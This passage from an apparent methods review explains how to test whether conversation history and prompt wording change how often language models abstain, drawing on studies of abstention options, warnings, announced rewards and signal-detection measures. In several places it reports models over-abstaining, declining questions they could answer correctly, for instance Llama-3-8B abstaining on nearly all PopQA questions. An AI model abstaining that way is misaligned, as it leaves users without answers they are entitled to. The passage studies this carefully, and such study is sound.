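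Replacing long replies with one word also shortens the conversation, which might explain the gain. As a control, the researchers repeated "Acknowledged" until the filler had as many words as the original reply. Across the 264 conversations compared, the score rose by 0.069 with the short filler and by 0.068 with the long one. The 95% interval for the difference is −0.039 to +0.035, so length may still have a small effect but is unlikely to account for the whole gain.

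The average combines large changes in both directions. Among tasks scored only as pass or fail, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures, though some of these results would have changed in any rerun. Scores rose by 0.223 for calling software functions but fell by 0.133 for writing code, perhaps because earlier replies contained code that the model still needed. A test of abstention should report how many questions changed from an answer to an abstention and how many changed the other way, since the two can cancel out in an average.

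Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, removed the assistant's replies from 350 real conversations. They kept the user's messages and put the placeholder "[Response provided]" where each reply had been. GPT-5 then judged whether the model's next reply was better with the full history or without the earlier replies. Removing the earlier replies lowered quality modestly, while removing the user's messages as well lowered it much more. The effect also depended on whether the model had written the earlier replies itself. In the main experiment, they came from the conversation logs, and other models had written most of them. When the researchers used the model's own earlier replies instead, the model often did about as well without them.

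This design would need a change to test abstention. The version with placeholders also had a system message telling the model to focus only on answering the user's latest message, while the full conversation did not. That instruction could itself make a model more willing to answer.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether length caused errors to spread from one reply to the next. They took 96 replies in which GPT-5.2 had repeated an earlier mistake or held on to an earlier task, and replaced the assistant's previous turns with Wikipedia text or computer code of the same length. The judge found none of these problems in the new replies. Length alone was therefore not the cause, though a model is unlikely to repeat a false fact that has been removed from the conversation.

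Neither nonsense nor "Acknowledged" is a fully neutral filler. In one of the new replies, GPT-5.2 apologised because "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies". A model that treats nonsense as its own earlier output might well answer the next question more cautiously. "Acknowledged" does not answer a factual question, and the model could copy that failure to answer. A third option is a history of small chores, such as putting words in alphabetical order, with correct replies. This changes the user's turns, but if all three fillers lead to similar results, the choice of filler matters little.

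Neither team measured abstention as its main outcome. Li and colleagues used the standard score for each task, such as whether the code passed its tests. Huang and colleagues used judged quality, focus on the topic, accuracy in mathematics and the number of repeated errors. Their results are good evidence that a model's earlier replies affect its later ones, but the gain of 0.069 does not estimate any change in abstention.

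Şenol's experiment comes closer to a fair test. When Mistral-7B could see only the user's messages, it solved 17 of 48 problems. With its own earlier replies in the conversation, it solved 3, because it tended to ask for more information even after the user had given the last piece. This over-abstention may have come from copying its earlier requests, which were sensible at the time. But leaving out the replies also shortened the conversation and moved the user's messages closer together, and Şenol doesn't attribute the effect to the content of the replies alone.

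### Asking again without the option to abstain

To tell whether an abstention was justified, a tester has to find out what the model would have answered. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) re-asked the true-or-false questions on which models had chosen "Unknown", this time without that option. The models got about 66% right.

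Guessing gives 50%, so 66% is a modest result. A model that knew about a third of the answers and tossed a coin for the rest would reach it. Open questions such as Schlingensief's occupation don't have this problem, because a blind guess is almost never right. For those questions, the tester can tell the model to give its best guess instead of allowing it to abstain.

Three precautions make these forced answers more useful:

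- Force an answer to every question, including those that the model answered the first time. Otherwise there is no overall accuracy to compare the abstentions with.
- Put the forced question after the same history. If forced accuracy falls from 60% in a fresh chat to 50% after the history, the history has made the answers themselves worse.
- Sample several forced answers, because a single one may be right by luck.

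Forced answers also show whether a model abstains at random. If it does, its accuracy should be the same on the questions it abstained from as on the full test. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) applies this check to models trained with different penalties for wrong answers. The forced answers come from a model trained without a penalty. That model did worse on every set of abstained questions than on the full test, so the abstentions were not random. Some were still unjustified. On a set of mathematics problems, the model without a penalty solved a third of those the penalty-1 model had abstained from, and three quarters of those the penalty-10 model had abstained from.

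### A higher threshold or better discrimination

A history that makes a model abstain more often may have raised its answering threshold, or it may have improved its discrimination, which is how well the model separates questions it would get wrong from those it would get right when deciding whether to abstain. Suppose a model would get 60 of 100 questions right if forced to answer. In a fresh chat, it abstains on 10 questions, 8 of which it would have got wrong. After some history, it abstains on 30. The table shows three ways this could happen, assuming the history doesn't change the forced answers.

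| | Fresh chat | Better discrimination | Higher threshold | Random abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstentions that would have been wrong | 8 | 26 | 20 | 12 |
| Abstentions that would have been right | 2 | 4 | 10 | 18 |
| Correct answers (C) | 58 | 56 | 50 | 42 |
| False answers (I) | 32 | 14 | 20 | 28 |
| Accuracy among attempts | 64% | 80% | 71% | 60% |
| Hallucination rate | 76% | 32% | 40% | 48% |
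| d′ | 0.99 | 1.89 | 0.97 | 0.00 |

The last row comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people notice faint signals. Imagine that every question produces a certain amount of doubt in the model, usually more when its answer would be wrong, and that the model abstains when the doubt passes a certain level. The measure d′ is the distance between the average doubt for wrong answers and the average doubt for right ones, in standard deviations. Let H be the share of would-be-wrong questions on which the model abstains and F the share of would-be-right questions on which it does. Then

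d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.2) = −0.84. In the fresh chat, H is 8/40 and F is 2/60, which gives −0.84 + 1.83 = 0.99. With the higher threshold, H is 20/40 and F is 10/60, which gives 0 + 0.97 = 0.97.

The model with the higher threshold is no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, but its accuracy among attempts rises from 64% to 71% because it drops more of its doubtful answers. Even when the model abstains at random, the hallucination rate falls from 76% to 48%. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about false answers as a share of all questions. The share of abstentions that are justified can mislead in the opposite direction, since it drops from 80% to 67% with the higher threshold while d′ hardly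 changes.

A higher threshold may still be useful. Here it prevents 12 false answers and 8 correct ones, which is a net gain if a false answer loses 1 point.

Signal detection theory also has a measure of the threshold, the criterion c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]. In this example, c is the amount of doubt the model tolerates before it abstains, so a higher answering threshold means a lower c. It falls from 1.34 in the fresh chat to 0.48 with the higher threshold. It also falls to 0.56 in the column for better discrimination, so the history there has changed both the threshold and discrimination.

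Real models can have similar discrimination and very different thresholds. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) discuss a test of whether models call a tool only when they should. Two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, scored 0.65 and 0.64, but the first rarely called the tool and the second called it on most questions. Dong and colleagues also shifted the criterion of several models by changing their internal activations. When they trained four models to imitate the altered versions, sensitivity, their term for discrimination, did not change significantly. Instructions may work in a similar way. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) studies policy refusals and reports that system prompts affect c more than d′.

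The value of d′ depends on the assumption that doubt varies equally among right and wrong answers. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) explains how to correct for unequal variation, which requires measurements at several thresholds. A tester can get these by stating different confidence targets in the final question. The area under the curve of H against F then measures discrimination without any assumption about the shape of the two distributions. A share of 0 or 1 also causes a problem because its z is infinite. This happens, for example, when a model never abstains on a question it would have got right. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of abstentions and 1 to the number of questions before calculating each share. In the example, this changes 0.99 and 0.97 to 0.92 and 0.95, which reverses their order, so a gap of this size is not evidence of a real difference.

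Zhang and colleagues avoid d′ by comparing error rates at the same number of attempts. They imagine one model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and another that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The second might also reach 99% if it gave only its most confident answers, so these figures don't show which model is better at abstaining. To test a history this way, the tester estimates the model's confidence in each answer from the fresh chat, for instance by checking how often repeated answers agree, and withholds the 30 least certain answers. If 20 of the remaining 70 are false, the history with the higher threshold did no better than a stricter cut-off in the fresh chat.

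The tester can also pair questions. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. It pairs each task that an agent should complete with a version containing one change that makes abstaining the right choice. An agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so an agent that always acts or always abstains scores 0%, and one that decides at random whether to act scores at most 25%. For factual questions, Itai and colleagues' prompts about *Pride and Prejudice* and an invented novel form such a pair.

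### Repeated samples and paired comparisons

A fair test needs more than one reply per question, because the same chat can produce different replies even at temperature 0, the setting at which a model should always pick the most probable token. Li and colleagues took 60 cases in which changing one assistant turn had a large effect and ran each twice more at this setting. All three runs agreed in only 43 cases on whether the change helped, hurt or made no difference.

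More replies to the same question do not count as more questions. If a model gives the same reply all five times, 100 questions with five replies each contain no more information than 100 single replies. Treating them as 500 separate results would make the margin of error too small by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. The Python library described in *evalci* (2026) therefore resamples questions together with all their replies. It draws many random sets of questions, allowing repeats within a set, and calculates the margin of error from the spread of the results.

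*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating the difference for each question before averaging. Some questions are hard after any history, and this part of the variation cancels out. Let dᵢ be the change in the share of abstentions on question i, d̄ the average change and n the number of questions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard error of d̄ as

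√[ Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) ].

Suppose a model replies to each of 100 questions once without the history and once with it. With the history, 22 replies change from an answer to an abstention and 2 change from an abstention to an answer. The abstention rate rises by 20 percentage points with a standard error of 4.5 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11 to 29 points.

With one yes-or-no result per question, McNemar's test is a simple alternative. It uses only the questions whose result changed. If the history had no effect, changes in either direction would be equally likely. In Şenol's experiment, Mistral-7B solved 16 problems only without its earlier replies and 2 only with them. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 0.13% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

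A tester who compares five histories with a fresh chat has five chances to find an effect by luck. Holm's correction compensates by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one less, and so on. Şenol tested three models, with p-values of 0.0013, 0.013 and 0.125. After correction they were 0.004, 0.026 and 0.125, so the effect was significant for Mistral-7B and GPT-4o-mini but not for Llama-4 Scout.

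Some checks must be planned from the start. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model under the same conditions. Here, that means comparing two batches of fresh chats, where any difference is noise. The test should also include a history that is certain to have an effect, such as one in which the user tells the model to reply "I don't know" to everything. If the test doesn't detect that effect, something is wrong with the set-up. To claim that a history has no effect, the tester must decide in advance how small a change counts as none, say 3 points, and show that the whole 95% interval lies within that range. A non-significant result isn't enough, because it could come from having too few questions.

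The number of questions needed depends on how many the model answers in one condition but abstains on in the other. If 15% change in this way, a tester needs about 460 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point change in the abstention rate. Changes in discrimination are harder to detect because d′ depends on small counts. In the worked example, the model in the fresh chat abstained on only two questions it would have got right. One more such abstention would have lowered d′ from 0.99 to 0.80, and one fewer would have raised it to 1.29. The 95% margin of error for the 0.99 estimate is about ±0.75, so with 100 questions, even the improvement to 1.89 could be chance. With 1,000 questions and the same proportions, the margin would shrink to about ±0.24.

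## Whether an explicit option to abstain reduces false answers

A prompt can offer an explicit option to abstain in four ways: as permission in the instructions, as an extra answer choice, with a warning about mistakes, or with announced rewards and penalties. The option usually reduces false answers, but it also removes some correct ones, so its value depends on how many of each it removes.

Suppose adding an option to abstain removes 10 correct answers and 20 false ones, so a third of the removed answers were correct. As in the comparison of models A and B, losing the correct answers is worth accepting if the user's confidence target is above one third. A user who wants answers only when they are at least 50% likely to be right would benefit from this option.

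### Permission in the instructions

The simplest option is a sentence such as "If you truly don't know, first say 'I don't know.'" Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) used this sentence in *I-CALM* as a baseline for their own method, which adds stated confidence, announced points and a list of norms. They tested both on PopQA, a set of 14,267 questions, many of them obscure, about facts such as people's occupations. The table gives rounded results per 100 questions, calculated from the paper's attempt and error rates.

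| Model | Prompt | Correct | False | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Question only | 45 | 52 | 3 |
| GPT-5 mini | Permission | 23 | 6 | 71 |
| GPT-5 mini | I-CALM | 36 | 20 | 44 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | Question only | 56 | 44 | 0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | Permission | 48 | 23 | 30 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | I-CALM | 48 | 23 | 29 |
| Llama-3-8B | Question only | 31 | 66 | 4 |
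| Llama-3-8B | Permission | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Llama-3-8B | I-CALM | 22 | 23 | 55 |

When allowed to abstain, GPT-5 mini gave 46 fewer false answers and 22 fewer correct ones, so about a third of the removed answers were correct. For Gemini, a little over a quarter of the removed answers were correct. Llama-3-8B abstained on 99.8% of the questions, although it could answer almost a third of them correctly.

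The baseline may exaggerate the effect on GPT-5 mini. The question-only prompt required every reply to begin with "Answer:", which leaves little room for abstaining, and GPT-5 mini answered every question in SimpleQA Verified. But Kalai and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of the original SimpleQA questions unless they told it to guess. Zong and colleagues also set the model's reasoning effort to minimal, which may explain part of the difference. Their appendix lists "GPT-5 mini" under the identifier of GPT-5.5 without explanation, so it is unclear which model they tested.

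The permission prompt also told the model to add its best guess after "I don't know", in the same reply. About 36% of GPT-5 mini's abstentions and 31% of Gemini's came with a correct guess, which gives an estimate of over-abstention. But the request for a guess might encourage abstention, because a model that says "I don't know" can still give its answer.

On the harder questions of SimpleQA Verified, permission to abstain cut GPT-5 mini's false answers from 87 to 13 per 100 questions and its correct answers from 13 to 3. The model abstained on 85% of the questions it would have got wrong and 76% of those it would have got right. It hardly distinguished between the two, so false answers fell mostly because it answered far fewer questions.

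### An extra answer choice and a warning

A multiple-choice test can list abstention as one of the answers. In *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues (2024) gave six models 2,900 questions with five choices each, one of which was "I Don't Know/None of the above". In half of the questions, they replaced the correct answer with a wrong one, so that abstaining was correct. They used three versions of the prompt. The first only offered the choice to abstain, the second also warned that a wrong answer would have negative consequences, and the third gave a more severe warning.

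The set includes 900 questions about Carnatic music, a classical tradition of southern India. With the choice alone, GPT-4 Turbo answered 48% of the answerable Carnatic music questions correctly and 44% falsely, and abstained on 8%. With the severe warning, it answered 38% correctly and 31% falsely, and abstained on 31%, so about 42% of the answers it no longer gave were correct. The warning helped more on questions without a correct answer, where its abstention rate rose from 33% to 62%.

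A stronger warning did not always produce more abstentions. Mixtral 8x22B abstained on 53% of the music questions after the milder warning and on about 44% after the severe one. Neither warning had much effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which picked the abstention choice on 0.3% of the questions without a warning, 6% with the milder one and 4% with the severe one, although abstaining was correct for half of the questions.

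The experiment combined "I don't know" and "none of the above" into one choice, so a model that picks it because the correct answer is missing gets the same label as one that picks it because it has no knowledge of the subject. Every version of the prompt also included this choice, so the experiment measures the effect of the warnings but not of the choice itself.

Ling and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite on questions from ARC (school science), MedQA (medical licensing exams) and MMLU (57 academic subjects), with and without "Unknown" as a fifth choice. The extra choice had almost no effect because the models picked it on only 1.2% of the questions. Averaged over the three models and three tests, correct answers fell from 91.2% to 90.2% and false answers from 8.8% to 8.5%.

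### "Unknown" in true-or-false logic questions

The same option had a large effect when Ling and colleagues added it to true-or-false logic questions. They took 500 questions each from FLD, a set of computer-generated deductions, and FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by people. In one FOLIO question, the model had to judge whether Jack is "a thing and an iPhone". The premises are that Jack is an employee or a wage earner, all employees are wage earners, all wage earners are human, and Jack is either a human or a phone. Jack is therefore a human and not a phone, so the statement is false. GPT-5.4-nano answered "False" when it had to choose between true and false, but "Uncertain" when the prompt offered that option.

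The table shows the results in percent. The false answers are calculated as the remainder, which includes a few unusable replies.

| Model | Test | Correct without option | Correct with option | False without option | False with option | Abstained with option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | FLD | 78.4 | 53.0 | 21.6 | 4.6 | 42.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | FOLIO | 87.0 | 75.4 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 19.4 |
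| GPT-5.4-nano | FLD | 61.9 | 23.2 | 38.1 | 7.4 | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | FOLIO | 84.2 | 72.0 | 15.8 | 5.8 | 22.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | FLD | 76.5 | 54.1 | 23.5 | 7.3 | 38.6 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | FOLIO | 88.0 | 79.2 | 12.0 | 5.4 | 15.4 |

On average, when given an explicit option to abstain, the models abstained on 34.5% of the questions and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. False answers fell from about 21% to 6%. About 57% of the removed answers were correct, so the option helps only users who want to be more than about 57% sure of an answer. Ling and colleagues call the effect "abstention inflation" and emphasise the loss of accuracy, but for a user who wants to be 75% sure, these models score better with the option.

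The exact form of the option made little difference. Replacing "Unknown" with "Indeterminate" or "I don't know" had no significant effect. Moving the option within the list changed the abstention rate by at most 4.1 points, and labelling the choices A, B and C changed it by at most 6.3. When the researchers replaced "Unknown" with unrelated words, "Triangular" and "Cerulean", the abstention rate stayed within 6.2 points of the original, and the models explicitly gave the unrelated word as their final answer. One model's response described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

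Ling and colleagues conclude that adding an extra option causes the abstentions, whatever the option means. But adding the option to the FLD prompt also changed the instruction, from deciding whether the hypothesis was "logically true or false" to deciding whether it was "true, false, or undetermined". This wording stayed when "Triangular" replaced "Unknown", so a model could treat "Triangular" as meaning "undetermined". Adding the random word to the original true-or-false instruction would be a fairer test. The instruction did not change in this way in the multiple-choice prompts, which may be one reason the option had so little effect there.

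Models abstained more often on harder problems. On two thirds of the questions where a model had abstained, it answered "Unknown" again in all three further runs. The two smallest Gemma 4 models abstained much more after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, but this difference largely disappeared in the models with 26 and 31 billion parameters. The three main models may differ from the public versions. Ling and colleagues accessed them through a partner company that runs them on its own computers, and they report that the models perform very differently there.

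### Did the models have the answer before they abstained?

Ling and colleagues argue from three kinds of evidence that the models often compute the answer and then override it in their late layers.

The first is the repeated questions, on which the models got 66% right without the option. Each question was asked again in the same chat, and the user told the model to pay more attention, said that reasoning could settle the question, and demanded "True" or "False". The second attempt and the encouragement may have helped the model find an answer that it did not have before. Accuracy also varied widely. GPT-5.4-nano got 52.5% of its abstained FLD questions right, which is no better than guessing, while the highest rate for any model and test was 83.4%.

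The researchers also used a smaller language model to identify the conclusion of the reasoning that the models wrote before their final answers. This smaller model was trained to judge whether one text implies another. It failed to find the correct conclusion in 34.4% of the texts without the option to abstain and in 37.0% with it, a much smaller change than the 19.8-point drop in accuracy. But when the models abstained, it found the correct answer in 40.6% of the texts and the opposite answer in 37.4%. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that this is indistinguishable from an even split, so it does not show that the models had the answer.

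The evidence about layers comes from comparing two prompts on Olmo-3-7B, an open model. One prompt allowed the answers PROVED and DISPROVED, and the other also allowed UNKNOWN. A language model calculates each token in a series of layers, and the researchers used a method called the logit lens to convert the result after each layer into token probabilities, as if that layer were the last. Adding the option made UNKNOWN more likely relative to the other two answers, with a sharp rise only in the last 8 of 33 layers. After the final layer, the rise in log-probability was 11.7 for a version trained on instructions, 5.4 for the base version and 0.6 for a version trained by reinforcement learning.

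This shows where in the model UNKNOWN becomes likely and suggests that instruction training strengthens the effect. It does not show that an earlier layer held the correct answer, because the researchers did not measure whether the middle layers correctly favoured PROVED or DISPROVED. A model that had found no proof could produce the same late rise. Ling and colleagues say they infer from the repeated questions that the model preserved the answer, so the claim that UNKNOWN overrides a correct answer depends mainly on that experiment.

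### From logic problems to recalled facts

In a logic problem, "Unknown" means that the premises don't determine the answer. When Ling and colleagues asked the models whether they had abstained because the question was difficult or because it lacked sufficient information, the models chose insufficient information in 94.6% to 100% of cases. A model that says it doesn't know Schlingensief's occupation is instead making a claim about its own knowledge, since that question clearly has an answer.

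Removing the option also gives the model a hint about the answer in a logic problem. If only "True" and "False" remain, a model that cannot derive the statement may conclude that it is false. This strategy does not help with an open question about someone's occupation. For these reasons, neither the 19.8-point loss nor the 66% success rate is a good estimate for recalled facts.

Ling and colleagues also added "Unknown" to LogiQA, a set of multiple-choice logic questions. GPT-5.4-nano got only half of these right without the option. With the option, it chose "Unknown" on 5.6% of them and its accuracy fell by 0.4 points. Hard logic questions alone therefore don't explain the contrast between the tests. The true-or-false task, or the word "undetermined" in its instructions, probably matters too.

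Over-abstention also occurs on open factual questions. In Zong and colleagues' PopQA test, about a third of the abstentions after plain permission were on questions the model could have answered correctly. Ling and colleagues estimate, after allowing for lucky guesses, that models knew the answer in a similar share of abstentions, though the match may be a coincidence. The multiple-choice results on science and medicine show that the effect is not universal, but these models already answered about 91% of those questions correctly and had little reason to abstain.

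### Stated confidence, rewards and norms

I-CALM combines permission to abstain with three additions. The model must rate its confidence in each answer from 0 to 1. The prompt also describes a scoring scheme that gives 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a false one and 0.4 for "I don't know". A system message lists five norms: be truthful, be humble, be responsible, be clear and avoid assumptions without evidence. If the model abstains, it adds a best guess and its confidence in that guess. The points are only described in the prompt, not used to train the model.

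On PopQA, I-CALM reduced GPT-5 mini's false answers from 52 to 20 per 100 questions and its correct answers from 45 to 36. Of the answers it removed, 22% were correct, compared with a third for plain permission. Plain permission removed about 14 more correct answers and 14 more false ones than I-CALM did, so a user with a confidence target above 50% would be better off with plain permission. On Gemini, the two prompts gave almost the same results. The main practical advantage of I-CALM was on Llama-3-8B, which answered 45% of the questions with I-CALM and almost none with plain permission.

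Zong and colleagues also removed one part of the prompt at a time. The table shows the results for GPT-5 mini per 100 PopQA questions, calculated from their rates.

| Prompt | Correct | False | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full I-CALM | 36 | 20 | 44 |
| Without rewards | 43 | 33 | 24 |
| Without stated confidence | 19 | 7 | 75 |
| Without norms | 39 | 29 | 32 |

The rewards and the norms both made the model abstain more, but the request for a confidence figure made it abstain less, possibly because the model could express doubt by answering and adding "0.3" instead of saying "I don't know". This effect is another reason to make the same request in every version of a chat.

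The wording of the norms can also change the answers themselves. When Zong and colleagues kept only the norm about assumptions without evidence, 61% of all answers were wrong, counting the best guesses after abstentions, compared with 56% without any norms. If the guesses get worse, some abstentions will look more justified than they would with the answers given without norms.

### The size of the reward

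The announced points imply an answering threshold, just as a confidence target does. With 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a false one and g for abstaining, answering scores higher on average than abstaining when the chance of being right is greater than (1 + g)/2. The threshold is 60% when g is 0.2, 70% when it is 0.4 and 90% when it is 0.8.

GPT-5 mini did not follow this rule. As the reward for abstaining rose from 0.2 to 0.8, the share of questions it answered under I-CALM went from 59% to 61%, when it should have fallen. More extreme rewards and penalties also had less effect than expected. Without the norms, the model answered 69% of the questions whether a false answer lost 1 point or 100. When abstaining earned 40 points and a correct answer only 1, the best strategy was to abstain every time, but the model still answered about 43% of the questions.

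Whether the prompt offered a reward for abstaining mattered more than the size of the reward. When the prompt mentioned only the points for correct and false answers, 85% of questions were answered. Adding a reward of 0.4 for abstaining lowered this to 69%, and adding the norms lowered it to 56%. The points seem to encourage caution in general rather than serve as a precise rule.

With the I-CALM prompt, GPT-5 mini abstained too rarely under the prompt's own scoring rules. It earned 0.34 points per question, while a model that always said "I don't know" would earn 0.40. Plain permission to abstain, under which the model abstained 71% of the time, would have earned 0.45. Plain permission is not necessarily the better prompt for every user, but these scores show how far the model was from the threshold that the announced points implied.

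### Better discrimination or a higher threshold

Zong and colleagues measure the quality of abstentions with Youden's J, which is the model's abstention rate on questions it would have answered wrongly minus its abstention rate on questions it would have answered correctly. They report that I-CALM had the highest J in 14 of 15 combinations of five models and three factual tests. However, J can rise when only the threshold changes. In the earlier example with 100 questions, the higher threshold raised J from 0.17 to 0.33, while d′ stayed at about 1.

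The same thing happened with GPT-5 mini on PopQA. J was 0.21 with stated confidence and points for correct and false answers, 0.38 with the added reward for abstaining, and 0.44 with the norms. The corresponding d′ values, calculated from the published rates, are 1.12, 1.23 and 1.22. The reward may have improved discrimination slightly, but the norms did not, and most of the gain in J came from a higher answering threshold.

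The result is similar for this model when the number of attempted answers is the same. Zong and colleagues asked the model to state its confidence, without rewards or norms, and kept only its most confident answers, as many as it gave under I-CALM. The table shows how many of the kept answers were false on PopQA.

| Model | Questions answered | False, confidence cut-off | False, I-CALM |
|---|---|---|---|
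| GPT-5 mini | 56% | 32.3% | 35.5% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 71% | 33.0% | 32.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 45% | 57.1% | 51.5% |

The simple confidence cut-off worked better than I-CALM for GPT-5 mini. The difference for Gemini is within the margins of error, and only Llama-3-8B did clearly better with I-CALM. The headline 28.7% improvement in J over the cut-off is the average of an 8% loss for GPT-5 mini, a 16% gain for Gemini and a 78% gain for Llama. The evidence for better discrimination therefore comes mostly from one small model, whose stated confidence was already a poor guide to whether its answers were correct.

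Training with a reward for abstaining can improve the answers as well as the decision to abstain. Zhang and colleagues studied TruthRL, a training method that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a false answer. They compared it with using the original model and withholding the answers that varied most in meaning across repeated samples. When both methods attempted the same number of questions, about 84% of TruthRL's abstentions fell on questions that the original model had got wrong, compared with 85% of the withheld answers, across three models and three factual tests. TruthRL's advantage came from better answers, with a net gain of about 5 correct answers for every 100 it gave. Training for accuracy alone and then withholding uncertain answers did slightly better than TruthRL, with an error rate 1.5 percentage points lower on average when a separate classifier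 estimated the confidence. Training with TruthRL also makes it hard to adjust the share of questions a model attempts afterwards. Even retraining with a different reward for abstaining changed that share by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine cases.

### Wording the option and checking it

For a test of conversation history, plain permission in the final question is the easiest option to interpret, for example "If you don't know the answer, reply 'I don't know'." Several precautions follow from the experiments:

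- Change nothing else when adding the option. Words such as "undetermined" suggest that some questions have no answer, and a required opening such as "Answer:" can discourage abstention.
- In multiple-choice questions, list "I don't know" and "none of the above" as separate choices.
- Ask for forced guesses in a separate request, so that the promise of a guess doesn't affect the decision to abstain.
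- Don't assume that the model will adopt the threshold implied by announced points. Measure how often it answers.

The tester should try the wording of the abstain option in a fresh chat before adding any history. If the model already abstains on nearly every question, as Llama-3-8B did, adding history can barely raise the abstention rate. If it almost never abstains, a history that makes it more willing to answer will have no visible effect. A starting rate of, say, 20% to 80% leaves room for a change in either direction.

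To check for over-abstention, the tester can select questions that the model answers correctly in several fresh chats without the option, then add the option and count how many answers become abstentions. These questions should be separate from the ones used to choose the wording, because a wording that suits one set may do worse on another. The tester also needs questions that the model reliably gets wrong. If the option turns 10% of the reliable answers and 60% of the wrong ones into abstentions, it is working as intended. Rates of 50% and 60% would mean that the model abstains almost regardless of whether it can answer correctly.

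Testing each conversation history with and without an explicit option to abstain is also useful, because it can show whether the option changes the history's effect. Earlier admissions of not knowing might have no effect on a model that has been told it may abstain, but a large effect on one that has not.

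## Effects of earlier admissions of ignorance, refusals and answers

Earlier turns can make a model abstain more or less often, depending on the model and what the turns contain. The evidence comes mostly from conversations in which the model wrote the earlier replies, and from prompts with sample questions. There seems to be no published test in which scripted admissions of ignorance precede an unrelated factual question, so the effect of the words "I don't know" alone has not been measured.

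### Earlier questions with and without answers

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* contains the closest experiment. It studies models that can search before replying, using 1,188 questions, half of which have no proper answer as written. Some of these ask about the future, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Others rest on a false premise, such as how many eggs tigers lay, or omit necessary details, such as which Georgia the user means when asking for its capital. The researchers matched the unanswerable questions with answerable ones of similar length and subject, so that neither factor would explain a difference in the results.

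The conversation experiment used chats of one to nine turns that all ended with the same question. The earlier questions were all unanswerable, all answerable or a random mix. After unanswerable questions, GPT-4o-mini abstained on unanswerable final questions about as often as in a fresh chat, or slightly more often as the chat grew longer. It abstained less often after answerable questions, and mixed questions lowered its abstention rate by a smaller amount. In most of the cases where it no longer abstained, it gave a false answer instead.

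The steady rate after unanswerable questions does not rule out an effect of earlier abstentions, because these histories probably contained many answers too. When GPT-4o-mini received the unanswerable questions one at a time and could search, it abstained on 47.6% of them. At that rate, eight unanswerable questions would lead to about four abstentions and four answers. A random mix would lead to about two abstentions on the unanswerable questions, and answerable questions would lead mostly to answers. A model that copied the share of abstentions in its history would therefore stay near 48% after unanswerable questions and abstain less after mixed or answerable ones, which fits the result. The experiment does not show what eight admissions of ignorance in a row would do.

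The grader also counted requests for clarification and corrections of a false premise as abstentions, so many of the abstentions were probably not admissions of ignorance. An earlier reply might, for example, have pointed out that tigers don't lay eggs. A model could copy the habit of checking the user's premises without becoming less sure of its facts.

Grading errors also make the slight rise over nine turns weak evidence of a real increase, even though the errors may not differ between histories. By default, GPT-4o-mini graded its own replies. A person labelled 100 of its replies to unanswerable questions and agreed with its grades on 84. In 10 of the 16 disagreements, GPT-4o-mini had labelled the reply an abstention and the person had not.

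The researchers report the conversation results only for GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The effect could be larger, smaller or absent in newer models. The abstention results also cover only final questions on which the model should have abstained, so they can't show whether a history of unanswerable questions makes the model abstain on questions it should answer. Nor can they show whether the history changed the model's ability to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones or only its threshold for answering.

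### Separating the questions from the replies

After eight answerable questions, GPT-4o-mini might have answered the ninth because it had answered the others. It might instead have treated the ninth as sensible because the earlier questions were, regardless of how it had replied to them. Replacing its earlier replies with "Acknowledged", as Li and colleagues did, would show how much those replies contribute.

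An earlier question can also supply information missing from the final question. If the user has already asked about the country of Georgia, "Tbilisi" is a reasonable reply to a later question about Georgia's capital. A grader given only the final question would count that answer as a failure to abstain. Any such cases would exaggerate the drop in abstention after answerable questions.

When the model received the questions one at a time, it retrieved 2,715 passages for the unanswerable half, 549 of which contained a hint that the question was flawed or had no answer. It retrieved 1,107 passages for the answerable half, 68 of which contained such a hint. If search results stay in the conversation, a history of unanswerable questions is therefore also longer than a history of answerable ones and contains about eight times as many of these hints.

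These hints are closely linked to abstention when they concern the current question. GPT-4o-mini abstained on 91% of unanswerable questions when every retrieved passage contained a hint, and on 18% when none did. Some of this gap may come from the questions themselves, since a famous unsolved problem is easier to recognise and more likely to have an article that calls it unsolved. Hints left over from earlier questions might have much less influence, but the experiment doesn't separate their effect from that of the model's replies.

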